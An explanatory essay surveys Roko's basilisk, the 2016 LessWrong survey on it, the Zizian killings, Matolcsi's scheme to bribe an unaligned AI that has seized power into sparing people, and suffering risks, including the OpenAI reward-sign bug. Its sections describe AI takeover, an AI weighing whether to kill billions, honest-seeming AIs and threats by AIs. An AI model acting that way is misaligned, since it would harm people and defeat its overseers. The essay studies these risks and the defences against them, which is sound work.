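Roko's post mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute who was worried enough to have terrible nightmares. Roko wrote that December that he wished he had never learned about these ideas, or even found the link that led him to transhumanism. RationalWiki's editors report receiving emails about the basilisk, without saying how many, and say that some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase the traces from which an AI might reconstruct them. They also quote Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of the institute, who said in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously.

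The writer Gwern Branwen, a long-standing LessWrong user, reported that "only a few" of the site's members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected when they did not know any such people.

The 2016 survey is the best attempt to count the people the basilisk affected. It drew 3,083 responses, though many people skipped the basilisk questions. Of the 2,077 who answered the first, 73 per cent knew what the basilisk was.

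| Question | People answering | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 1,469 | Yes 5.1%; yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons 23.1%; no 71.8% |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about it? | 1,606 | Yes 8.8%; yes, but only because I worry about everything 11.8%; no 79.4% |
| What is the longest you have spent worrying about it? | 1,518 | No time 47.0%; up to an hour 46.8%; a day or more 6.1% |
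| Are you worrying about it now? | 1,611 | Yes 1.8%; yes, but only because I worry about everything 3.7%; no 94.5% |

The 5.1 per cent amounts to 75 people, eight of whom had already said they did not know what the basilisk was. A few per cent of people will also say yes to almost anything in a survey, and the organiser regretted not having checked for this by asking whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus. The answers of the 23.1 per cent are harder to interpret. These people may have meant that the argument would work between ideal agents but not for them, which is roughly what some of its critics thought.

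The answers about worry are not entirely consistent. Only 21 per cent said they had ever felt anxious, but 53 per cent reported spending at least a few seconds worrying. Some respondents may have counted thinking the argument over as worrying. The organiser wrote that 93.8 per cent of those who worried had stopped within an hour, but this figure includes everyone who never worried. Without them it is 88 per cent. Thirteen people said they had worried for a month or more, including four who said years.

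Autism was associated with more anxiety about the basilisk, as Auerbach's friend had guessed, but anxiety disorders and especially obsessive-compulsive disorder were associated with much more. This suggests some people were vulnerable because they found it hard to let go of any frightening thought, whatever they thought of decision theory.

Critics had accused the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Singularity Institute's new name, of profiting from fear of the basilisk. Respondents who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the institute. But they had given a total of about $6,600, some 5 per cent of all reported donations, which matches their share of those who answered. People who worry about the basilisk probably also worry about AI in general, and would have had a reason to donate anyway.

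Respondents chose to take this survey, so its percentages do not describe LessWrong's readers as a whole or everyone who has heard of the basilisk. The worst affected may have left the site, as Roko did, or avoided the questions. Others may have answered because the subject amused them. Nobody knows which group was larger. If the answers are honest, though, the survey shows that the fear was real for some people and lasted for months or years in a few. It also shows that hundreds of people who knew the argument well enough to judge it thought it was wrong.

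The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* quotes one respondent who called the basilisk a "Rational Devil" to go with superintelligent AI's "Rational Messiah". The anthropologist Beth Singler later studied the basilisk as a kind of implicit religion.

### The Zizians

People on the fringes of the same community have since been charged over several killings. The Zizians were a small group that had broken with the San Francisco Bay Area rationalist community. Outsiders named them after Jack LaSota, a transgender woman known as Ziz, whom the authorities describe as their apparent leader. According to The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*, investigators have connected the group with six deaths between 2022 and January 2025.

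The first was in California in 2022, when a member died during an attack on a landlord, Curtis Lind. Prosecutors charged two other members with murder and attempted murder. Disputes over whether the two are fit to stand trial have delayed the case for years, and Andy Ngo's *Zizian Death Cult Murder Trial Delayed Again* gives January 2027 as the tentative trial date. Ngo is a fiercely partisan writer who has a forthcoming book about the group, but he has followed the hearings closely.

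On New Year's Eve 2022, somebody shot Richard and Rita Zajko dead at their home in Pennsylvania. In June 2026, prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle, a member of the group, with first-degree murder and conspiracy. According to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*, the district attorney admitted that he had no "smoking gun". His evidence includes text messages, shell casings that match some from Michelle's garden in Vermont, and a recording in which a visitor to the house says "Mom". He believes she had help but does not know who helped her. In a letter released in 2025, she said she was innocent.

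Lind survived the 2022 attack but was killed in January 2025, before he could testify about it, and prosecutors have charged another member with the killing. Three days after his death, border agents stopped a car in Vermont, and the shooting that followed killed an agent, David Maland, and one of the car's occupants, Felix Bauckholt. Prosecutors accuse the driver, Teresa Youngblut, of opening fire on the agents, and are seeking the death penalty. She has pleaded not guilty, and her lawyers have questioned the accuracy of the officers' accounts (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). In late September the case was still far from trial. The judge complained that prosecutors were sharing evidence with the defence too slowly, and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

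Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive, and on 12 November 2026 she told a judge that she would represent herself, according to Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*. Ngo counts eight deaths rather than six.

Neither The Independent nor Ngo mentions the basilisk when describing the group's beliefs. The Independent describes radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and artificial intelligence, and Ngo's list adds effective altruism and anarchist politics. "Artificial intelligence" could include the basilisk, but it could equally mean the far more common fear that AI will kill everyone.

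Evidence that a member knew about the basilisk would do little to show that it motivated the violence, because nearly three quarters of the people who answered the 2016 survey question knew about it too. Stronger evidence would show that a member had acted to please a future machine or to escape its punishment, and prosecutors have described nothing of that kind in the Zajko case. Someone who fully believed Roko's argument would have a reason to give money to an AI project, but not to attack a landlord, their own parents or a border agent. If the prosecutors are right, some of the killings also had more ordinary motives, since Lind was a witness and Michelle Zajko had fallen out with her parents.

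## Hopes of being spared, rewarded or revived by a later AI, 2010 to 2026

People could hope for something from a future AI as well as fear it. In the comments under Roko's post, PeerInfinity, who also compiled the guide to Fun Theory, mentioned "rescue simulations", and another reader soon described what they might involve. In this account, most people wish the suffering in history had never happened. A friendly AI could not change the past, but it could simulate history many times and step in whenever something terrible was about to happen.

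Suppose a later AI simulates a child on a railway track 999 times and lifts the child clear each time. By the principle Bostrom used in his simulation argument, a child who cannot tell whether they are the original or a simulation should then be 99.9 per cent confident of rescue. But the train still hits the original child, and the AI has only created 999 more frightened children and spared them. One reader objected that even a superintelligence cannot alter a fact, and that it would probably have better things to do than simulate our unhappy world again.

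The reader who had worked out the idea also asked what people should conclude if something terrible has already happened to them. Someone might start out thinking it 50 per cent likely that an AI will one day run those 999 rescues. If it does, only one in 1,000 people in that position actually gets hurt, rather than all of them. Anyone who has been hurt should therefore lower their confidence in the rescues to about 0.1 per cent, although specialists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. The reader meant both questions to make hopes and fears about future superintelligences look absurd. The AI in this scenario would save people whatever they had done or believed.

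### Reviving the dead from their records

The Russian transhumanist Alexey Turchin proposed something similar for the dead in an essay called *You Only Live Twice*. He imagined a benevolent superintelligence that simulates the whole of human history as accurately as it can, using internet archives, DNA, writing, photographs, videos, the memories of living people and whatever advanced archaeology could recover. The simulation would leave out unbearable suffering, and people who died in it would move on to a pleasanter virtual world. This is close to Moravec's resurrection, but with a kinder motive, and Turchin has also urged living people to record as much about themselves as possible.

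Recordings might help an AI reconstruct a person more than the number of synapses in a brain suggests. At Landauer's two bits a second, a person retains about 3 × 10⁹ bits in 50 years. A camera running at a million bits a second would record 1.5 × 10¹⁵ bits over the same period, half a million times as much. But it would record what was in front of the person, which may have little to do with what they noticed or thought about it. Two sisters can remember the same dinner quite differently, and a film of the dinner wouldn't show what either of them remembered. The AI would have to invent nearly everything about a farm worker who died in 1700 and left one line in a parish register.

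The AI Turchin describes would try to revive everyone, without judging them. People who kept good diaries would have the best chance of coming back as themselves, so the AI would in a sense reward people for what they did, though not for being virtuous.

Turchin has also considered a hope that does not require an AI to do anything. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Believers in quantum immortality infer that they will always find themselves in a branch where they survive. The economist James Miller suggested a thought experiment about what such a believer should expect from AI, which Miller and Turchin discuss. You guess the tenth digit of π and go to sleep, and somebody flips seven coins. You die in the night unless you guessed correctly or all seven coins land heads. Your chance of waking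 is

1/10 + (9/10 × 1/128) ≈ 0.107,

so if you do wake, there is a 93 per cent chance that you guessed correctly. Someone who is certain of waking therefore seems entitled to 93 per cent confidence in the guess before going to bed, without having done any mathematics. By the same reasoning, a believer could conclude that AI is probably safe.

Miller and Turchin recognise that this looks like nonsense, but they take seriously the possibility that the believer's future survival shows up in present events, such as a war over Taiwan that slows AI down. Turchin goes further and suggests that he should find himself in a world where mind uploading is imminent and he will eventually merge with an eternal AI, though he admits that he might instead survive in a world of extreme suffering. The more ordinary view is that survival is evidence only for people who have already survived. Only prisoners who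 survive a firing squad can tell the story, but that gives a prisoner facing one no reason to conclude that the guns are empty.

### Paying an AI to be merciful

An AI that has just seized power might also be unsure whether its world is real. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposed using that doubt to protect people. Rolf Nelson had suggested a version of this idea on the SL4 mailing list in 2007, and Bostrom briefly discusses it in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

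Matolcsi supposes that a human civilisation builds an aligned superintelligence, one that shares its makers' values, and settles a large part of the universe. The civilisation then simulates many societies that are about to build a superintelligence, and waits for an unaligned AI to take over inside a simulation. If that AI prevents other dangerous AIs and rewrites itself so that it will never harm the people on Earth, the simulators appear, congratulate it and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before rewriting itself, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

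Suppose that the AI wants as many planets as it can get. Let *q* be its probability of being in one of these simulations, *c* the cost of sparing people if its world is real, and *r* the reward if its world is simulated. It should spare them if

*q* × *r* > (1 − *q*) × *c*.

If mercy costs one planet and earns ten, this holds whenever *q* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If a fraction *p* of civilisations like ours succeed in building an aligned superintelligence, and each of those runs *n* simulations, then

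*q* = *pn* / (*pn* + 1 − *p*).

If half the civilisations succeed and run two simulations each, the AI should think it two-thirds likely that it is in a simulation. If only one in a hundred succeeds, two simulations each bring *q* to 2 per cent, and the AI takes the planet. Ten simulations each are barely enough to make it spare the Earth. Each successful civilisation then hands over 100 planets while the AIs spare the Earth in 99 unsuccessful ones, and the deal always gives away more planets than it saves.

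Matolcsi reverses the roles in Roko's argument, so that humans judge the machine by how it treats people. The simulators reward the AI for its conduct, but it has to believe that it may be in a simulation, or it would have no reason to comply. Matolcsi would give it ten planets if it left people alive and free, less a deduction for each person it killed while taking over, and two if it killed everyone but kept their minds running as programs. He would add ten for improvements to the Earth.

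The people in these simulations might be conscious and might suffer. Matolcsi would prefer to use actors or unconscious puppets. If the AI could tell the difference, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed.

Nate Soares had already argued that nobody should expect decision theory to make an AI generous. An agent that follows a logical decision theory cooperates with its copy because doing so gets it more of what it wants. It gains nothing by being kind to people who would have switched it on whatever it did later. To strike a real bargain with an AI before releasing it, people would have to understand its mind well enough to tell an honest AI from one that only looks honest. Soares thought that people who understood minds that well could probably build a friendly AI instead.

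Matolcsi's plan avoids this difficulty, because the people giving up resources have already built a friendly AI. According to Matolcsi, Soares grudgingly accepted that such a plan might work, but he doubted that the winners would have enough to give. A 20 per cent chance of success need not mean that 20 per cent of worlds like ours succeed, because the outcome may already be settled in nearly all of them. Soares imagined a humanity that would succeed only if 75 more quantum events, each with even odds, turned out in its favour. There would then be about 4 × 10²² failures for each success. Figures that Matolcsi takes from the philosopher Toby Ord imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies, or 1.5 × 10²¹ stars at 100 billion per galaxy. Even if the winners gave away everything, they would have only one star for every 25 failed worlds. Matolcsi replied that Soares had started counting too late.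 Civilisations much like ours could have taken a different path 200 years ago, and some of those may have had far better odds.

Sparing people may also delay the AI's expansion into space. If it did not have to keep them alive, it might turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes and leave sooner. By Ord's estimate, a year's delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, which is one part in 5 billion of the total. Matolcsi allows for a loss of up to one part in 100 million, in case aliens are expanding towards us. At that rate, if half of all civilisations succeed, each successful one has to give up about a hundred-millionth of its resources to make up for a year's delay. If one in a million succeeds, each has to give up 1 per cent. If fewer than one in 100 million succeeds, even all their resources would not be enough. The plan can therefore work when success is quite unlikely,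 but not when it is as unlikely as in Soares's example.

Soares also doubted that the winners would simulate the right machines. They would not know which AI had killed people in other worlds, so they would have to spread their offers over a huge number of possible AIs, most of which never exist. A real AI, he argued, could then be confident that it was real. Matolcsi answered that the AI would know no more than the simulators about which worlds are real, so it could not tell from anything it saw that its own world was real. Neither convinced the other, and each offered to bet $100 on the verdict of independent judges.

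Even if the winners could give up planets for the deal, they might prefer to use them for something else. Soares guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should refuse the deal because it loses more planets than it saves. Matolcsi concedes this, but expects a good future to include people with other values, who could contribute planets from their own share. He adds that anyone who tells parents that AI will probably kill their children ought to be willing to give up a billionth of the future to prevent it.

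The plan also shares a problem with Roko's AI. By the time the winners run their simulations, nothing they do can affect an AI in another world, so a winner who follows causal decision theory would keep the planets. Matolcsi answers this partly with a public promise that he would use his own resources to carry out the plan, which he published mainly so that a future AI could read it. That gives the AI some reason to expect these simulators rather than others who might want something different, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about what Roko's AI would want. But Matolcsi does not call the plan a reliable defence. An AI might ignore arguments about simulators. It might also kill billions of people while taking over, because the planets it stood to lose for those deaths would matter far less to it than a better chance of seizing power before any other AI did.

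Scott Alexander had used similar ideas to speculate about God in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He published it on April Fools' Day, which he described as the one day when atheists may discuss the subject and still say they were joking. He also warned readers that the post might make it easier for God to blackmail them.

### Rewards for good deeds

If people build an aligned superintelligence, somebody will have to decide how to divide the universe. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thought the obvious answer was to ask the superintelligence. But he considered four schemes anyway, because what people expect to receive later may affect how they behave now.

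| Who would get the resources | Effect on people's behaviour now | Hubinger's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| People who already control resources, in proportion to what they control | They try to own AIs instead of making them safe | The owners may do nothing good with their share |
| Everyone alive at the time, equally | They spread their ideals and try to create more people who share them | The present generation would rule all later ones |
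| Whoever would put them to the best use | None | It gives people no reason to do good now, and they might not agree to it |
| People who did good beforehand, in proportion to the good they did | They try to do good | They may not go on doing good afterwards |

He did not want an AI to adopt any of these four unchanged. He preferred some mixture of rewarding past good and putting resources to the best use, but he expected a superintelligence to think of something better.

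Under a scheme that rewards past good, the AI judges people by results and gives no reward for belief. A reader pointed out that this would encourage reckless people. Suppose you can act alone, with a 10 per cent chance of saving the world and a 90 per cent chance of destroying it, or step aside for somebody with a 15 per cent chance of saving it. Everyone is safer if you step aside, but you would get no reward for saving the world. If you act alone, you have a 10 per cent chance of a large reward and no risk of punishment, because nobody would be left to punish you if you failed.

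The AI could avoid this by judging people on what they had good reason to expect. It could also punish recklessness. The same reader thought that if incentives were all that mattered, it would be hard to avoid some chance of hell for people who had been reckless with AI. Another reader suggested starting everyone with one share and reducing it for harm done, but never below zero, so that the AI would never set out to hurt anybody. The critic doubted that this would deter a selfish gambler and wondered whether capping the rewards might be better.

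A reward also comes too late to change what people did. But designers can build an AI to keep a promise of reward and tell people in advance that they have done so. People can then decide whether to trust the designers, which is at least easier than guessing how a machine that nobody has designed yet will behave.

### The permanent underclass

By early 2026, some well-paid people in Silicon Valley feared that the universe would go to those who already owned the most. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* describes the worry that within a few years AI will do all white-collar work, nobody will be able to rise by working, and everyone will be stuck for ever in the position they had. People console themselves that they can save enough money, or join a big AI company, before that happens. In this picture they only have to be rich by a certain date, and nobody judges them. One way to get rich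 is to help build the AI, which is roughly what was supposed to spare people from Roko's machine.

The essay argues that owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would not save any human, including billionaires. *On Owning Galaxies* is equally scornful of the idea that shareholders will soon trade their stock for moons and galaxies, which it attributes to a lack of imagination. A reply to it describes how property could survive. If superintelligences do what companies and governments ask and give them good advice, the existing order may change only gradually. The people in charge would be rich and would have strong reason to keep money valuable.

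Scott Alexander tried to reassure the worriers in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast read aloud in January 2026. He thought AI would almost certainly either kill everyone or make everyone rich, with only a small chance that a few oligarchs would take everything. Even then, he argued, the worst that could happen to you is owning a moon, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth. A tenth of a galaxy of 100 billion stars is 10 billion stars, more than one for every person now alive. Some readers were less confident that Amodei would keep his pledge once he owned galaxies.

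Alexander suggested that people should hope to be remembered instead. If humanity fills millions of galaxies, an enormous number of historians will study the few people who lived just before. His example was St Veronica, who is said to have given Jesus a cloth to wipe his face. She now has a feast day and churches around the world, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. So Alexander told the worriers to make some art, give to a cause or do something kind. But historians also remember people for bad conduct, as they do Pontius Pilate. Readers pointed out that Veronica is a legend who does not appear in the Bible's account of the crucifixion. Alexander replied that he was using her as a metaphor, but the metaphor is awkward because it suggests that people in the future may prefer an invented person to anyone who really lived.

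AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also addresses who owns the galaxies. In this scenario, which the project calls a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the epilogue, people can sell their claims to space, and the rich buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that this would shorten poorer people's lives. A mind needs usable energy to keep going, so someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The post compares the arrangement to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet Union fell, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control. It proposes banning the sale of the resources that determine how long a person lives, and leaving most of space for later generations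 to divide.

The epilogue also mentions a plan to give 10 per cent of the resources to people who behaved altruistically, a smaller version of the reward for good deeds that Hubinger considered. The critic doubts that this would change much, because people who expect their wealth to determine their place permanently will try to get rich rather than be good and hope for a prize. The critic also argues that some people will learn to pass any test of altruism the judges choose without being altruistic.

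## Endless suffering without a judge, 2011 to 2026

Roko's AI would have punished people for keeping their money. Other writers have worried about machines that might cause far more suffering, regardless of what anyone had done. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik (2011), who writes about how to reduce suffering, suggested that a civilisation with the energy of whole stars would run a great many minds, and that some of them would suffer. People might also take wild animals to other planets, where most would die young and painfully, as they do here. He revised the essay until 2019, and in it he gave a roughly 70 per cent chance that settling space would add more suffering than it removed. He left happiness out of this estimate, so it includes futures in which nearly everyone is happy.

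Tomasik helped to found the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, where colleagues took up the subject. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor complained in the center's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that people who discuss the distant future tend to consider only extinction and utopia. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defined a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

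Under this definition, the amount of suffering matters, not the proportion of beings who suffer. Althaus and Gloor gave the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, but there would still be a hundred trillion unhappy beings for every human who has ever lived. The definition also doesn't depend on who suffers, so an s-risk doesn't require resurrection or a theory of personal identity.

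### Pain as a by-product

A machine might create suffering because suffering is useful. Pain steers animals away from damage, and evolution has produced it, or something like it, in many species. It may therefore be a simple way to control behaviour. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that builds worker robots and programs, and gives them pain for the same reason. It might have much less use for joy. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that fear and disgust prompt particular actions, while joy makes an animal play, which builds skills and friendships for later. A machine that gave its workers everything they needed for the job would have little reason to let them play.

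In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a related danger that he called "mind crime". An AI trying to understand human psychology might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life many times to estimate how common aliens are, repeating the suffering of countless animals each time. Tomasik thought that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would run such experiments, since it would need a lot of science to turn a galaxy into paperclips.

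People might build something just as bad without a superintelligence. Bostrom imagined an economy of uploaded workers and pointed out that nobody knows whether happy minds would be the most productive. If anxious minds did better, employers would copy those. He described a worker running up a steep treadmill who sees that the next break is 49 years away and will also be death. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploaded workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his view depends on happiness and productivity going together.

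An AI may find that painless programs work just as well as ones that suffer. Ben West, whom Sotala and Gloor quote, argues that people who cause suffering are usually "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms exist because they produce cheap meat, and they would close if somebody could grow meat more cheaply without animals. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", in which a mistake feels slightly less wonderful than a success. Research may not require conscious subjects either, just as a bank can predict who will repay a loan without simulating the borrower's life. But an AI that did not care about suffering would choose the painless method only if it took no more resources.

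### Suffering as a threat

If one powerful agent cares about suffering and its rival does not, the rival can threaten to create suffering unless its demands are met. This is ordinary extortion between agents who exist at the same time and can talk to each other, so most of the objections to blackmail across time don't apply.

A well-meant safety measure could make such threats more likely. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal turns out to be faulty, but they warn against choosing "reduce suffering". Other superintelligences, if there were any, could win concessions from that AI by creating trillions of minds in pain, or by threatening to. They would have no reason to try this on an AI that wanted only paperclips, because it wouldn't care about the suffering.

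A singleton without rivals would be safe from this, unless it met aliens. Even rivals would usually do better to make a deal, because carrying out a threat uses up resources and gains nothing directly. Yet people go to war and go on strike when both sides would have been better off settling, often because each misjudged what the other would accept. Powerful AIs might judge this better, but they would have to be very good at it, since a single failed negotiation could create more suffering than there has been in all of human history.

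### People who want to be cruel

Some people enjoy hurting others, and many more think that criminals deserve to suffer. Technology could remove the limits on both cruelty and punishment. Torture victims now die or escape, but a digital victim might be unable to do either. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a state could keep criminals alive forever to torture them, and that online games could be full of conscious characters who exist only for players to kill. Such games would have some precedent in the gladiator fights that Roman crowds watched for fun.

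Hubinger considered dividing space among everyone alive, among other schemes, which would make this kind of cruelty easy. On Ord's estimate of 15 billion reachable galaxies, 8 billion people would get nearly two each. If one person in a million used theirs for torture, that would be 8,000 people with about 15,000 galaxies between them. Sotala and Gloor thought handing out planets or galaxies without rules about what happens there would practically guarantee widespread cruelty.

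One cruel person in charge of everything could be worse still. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* compares this danger with the systematic cruelty of past dictators. They needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, whereas a dictator with obedient machines would not need anyone's cooperation.

A ban on torturing digital minds would make these outcomes much less likely, and most people would presumably support one. Yudkowsky left such a ban out of CEV, but humanity could still adopt one itself. Enforcing it would be harder, because somebody would have to know what every large computer was doing, and anyone with that much power might become the next dictator.

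### Almost the right goal

An AI might also cause enormous suffering because its designers nearly succeeded in giving it human values. Tomasik calls this a "near miss" in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. A paperclip maximiser would create minds only when they helped it make paperclips. An AI with roughly human values might fill galaxies with minds for their own sake, so a small mistake about what is good for them would matter a great deal.

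In one of Tomasik's examples, an AI is supposed to create as many happy minds as it can, but its definition of happiness is slightly wrong. It builds brains a little different from ours, and the resulting minds suffer from depression and anxiety. In a more extreme case, the AI has a perfect description of human values, *V*, and is told to maximise *V*, but an error adds a minus sign and it maximises −*V* instead. It then makes the universe as bad as it can by human standards, which is worse than if its designers had understood human values less well.

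Engineers have made this mistake on a small scale. In work published in 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced nonsense, but the bug also affected the term that kept the model close to ordinary language, so its writing remained fluent. The researchers had told the raters to give sexually explicit passages very low scores, and the model soon wrote only such passages. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

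They could then fix the bug, which they might not have been able to do if the machine controlled the world. Designers can guard against sign errors quite easily. Tomasik suggests using error-correcting memory and having independent teams each write out the goal, then comparing their versions. He considers the reversed sign a toy example and the misconfigured brains slightly more realistic. Those brains would also be harder to prevent, because every team might share the same mistaken idea of happiness.

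Near misses complicate the case for alignment research. The risk of one is highest at some intermediate amount of research, because an AI built with none would be nowhere near human values and perfect research would produce one that shared them. Tomasik does not claim to know whether more research would now raise or lower that risk. He is also unsure that a near miss would be worse overall than a paperclip maximiser. An AI that had learned most of what people care about might at least avoid the worst kinds of agony, which a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to do.

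Someone who wants to teach an AI to minimise suffering faces an awkward calculation. Suppose that the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering it could possibly contain. The most a successful AI could do is remove that millionth, while one with the wrong sign would create all of it. If *p* is the chance of a reversed sign, teaching the AI is worthwhile only if, roughly,

*p* < 1/1,000,000.

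Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, and he still thinks it is probably good that researchers care about suffering. But the calculation is a reason to be careful about programming that concern directly into a machine.

### Keeping the opposite out of reach

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that an AI's design should be very different from any design that could produce a fate worse than death. He doubted that a powerful AI could be kept equally far from designs that would merely kill everyone, because almost any goal would lead to that outcome once the limits on the AI failed. Far fewer designs would lead to endless torment, since the AI would have to be able to identify the worst outcomes and have some reason to bring them about.

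He considered adding a decoy to the AI's goal, so that the AI would rank as the worst possible outcome a harmless event, someone writing a particular meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. If the sign of the goal were then reversed, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper with that string on them, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would threaten to write the string instead of threatening to torture people.

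Yudkowsky did not think this would work. The AI would notice that nobody had any reason to write the string except that the AI hated it, so it would leave out the hatred when designing its successor. He suggested choosing an event that would sometimes happen anyway, which would give the AI a reason to keep caring about it a little.

He preferred to keep a full account of human values out of an early AI. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators had not approved. People labelling examples could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing the sign of the AI's goal would then not direct it towards torture, because it would have no description of torture as worse than death.

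This advice conflicts with building CEV first, since a machine that works out everything humanity wants can also work out what humanity would hate most. It is also harder to follow with AI systems that learn from a large share of the internet, which includes many descriptions of hell. A system can know about hell without having a goal that refers to it, but that knowledge puts it closer to having such a goal than Yudkowsky wanted.

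### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is a decoy for extortionists, like the worthless token that protected a factory. Suppose a rival demands 10 units of resources from a compassionate AI and threatens to create suffering that the AI's makers consider as bad as losing 100 units. The AI gives in 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise the talks break down, and the rival spends 1 unit carrying out its threat.

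The makers now give their AI a surrogate goal. It treats the rival painting a certain asteroid purple as exactly as bad as the suffering, and it responds to threats of either in the same way, as in the version that *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* uses. The rival loses 0.9 units by painting the asteroid, and the makers don't care what colour it is.

| | Rival threatens suffering | Rival threatens to paint the asteroid |
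|---|---|---|
| Rival's average gain | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 6.73 |
| Makers' average loss | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

The rival does slightly better by threatening the asteroid, so it has a reason to switch. The makers still lose resources when their AI gives in, but if the talks fail, the result is a purple asteroid instead of a hell.

The decoy should take only slightly fewer units to attack than the thing it protects. If creating the suffering had taken 30 of the rival's units instead of 1, the rival would have lost an average of 2 units by making the threat, and would have left the AI alone. An asteroid that took few units to paint would then have given the rival a profitable threat it did not have before, and the makers would have lost 7 units with no benefit.

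Yudkowsky's objection to his own decoy seems to apply here too, because an AI that can rewrite itself might remove a concern that does nothing but attract threats. If the rival expects that, it will go back to threatening suffering.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) introduces the wider idea with Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice and Bob can play it or take $5 each. The better choice depends on who would swerve, which may be impossible to predict. A safe Pareto improvement on the game would leave neither of them worse off whoever swerved, so they could choose it without predicting who would. The purple asteroid is a safe Pareto improvement if the rival always switches to it, because each possible ending stays the same except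 that nobody suffers.

There are other ways to achieve this besides surrogate goals. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs negotiate as they normally would, and if they are heading for a wasteful conflict, they replace it with an outcome that both prefer. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. All these methods are more useful in practice against extortion than against the other causes of suffering, since no bargain will stop a machine that has no opponent and causes pain because doing so serves its goals.

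### Too unlikely to matter?

Each of these stories sounds far-fetched. Althaus and Gloor reply that only one of them has to come true. If there were ten independent ways for a future to go this badly, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

Roko's argument, by contrast, fails if any one of a long list of conditions is false. But the routes to astronomical suffering are not independent, because nearly all of them require computers that can feel and a civilisation that builds a vast number of them. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the routes that depend on it have a combined chance of at most 5 per cent, however many there are.

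Carl Shulman, another researcher, gave a reason to expect more happiness than suffering. He considered civilisations that use some of their resources to produce as much pleasure or pain as possible from each unit of energy. Far more people would want to produce pleasure, he argued, so even slight benevolence could make happiness outweigh suffering. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes a mostly miserable future less likely, but say that a mostly happy one could still contain an astronomical amount of suffering.

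Althaus and Gloor expect more happiness than suffering, but they object to the confidence of some prominent effective altruists, who told them that happiness would outweigh suffering by a million to one. They suspect that people underestimate the danger because it is horrible to think about. That may explain why few people study the danger, but it does not make it more likely. Their better evidence is evolution, which does not select for welfare and has already produced immense animal suffering.

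Precautions against an unlikely danger can still be worthwhile if they take little effort. Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) concentrates on s-risks he considers realistic and avoidable. Rozas (2023), reviewing the book, reports Baumann's argument that the risks are not negligible and that what people do now could raise or lower them. Roko's AI would have demanded that people give away all their money, but checking a program for sign errors requires no such sacrifice. Much of the other work, such as avoiding arms races and making AI do what people intend, would be useful even if no machine ever felt anything.

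### Whether programs can suffer

Nobody has settled whether programs can feel, and the answer may differ from one program to another. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that suffering may require a particular kind of self-model, a system's representation of itself. If he is right, simple worker programs would probably not suffer, but detailed simulations of people still might. The danger of suffering as a by-product would then be much smaller, while the danger of mind crime would stay about the same.

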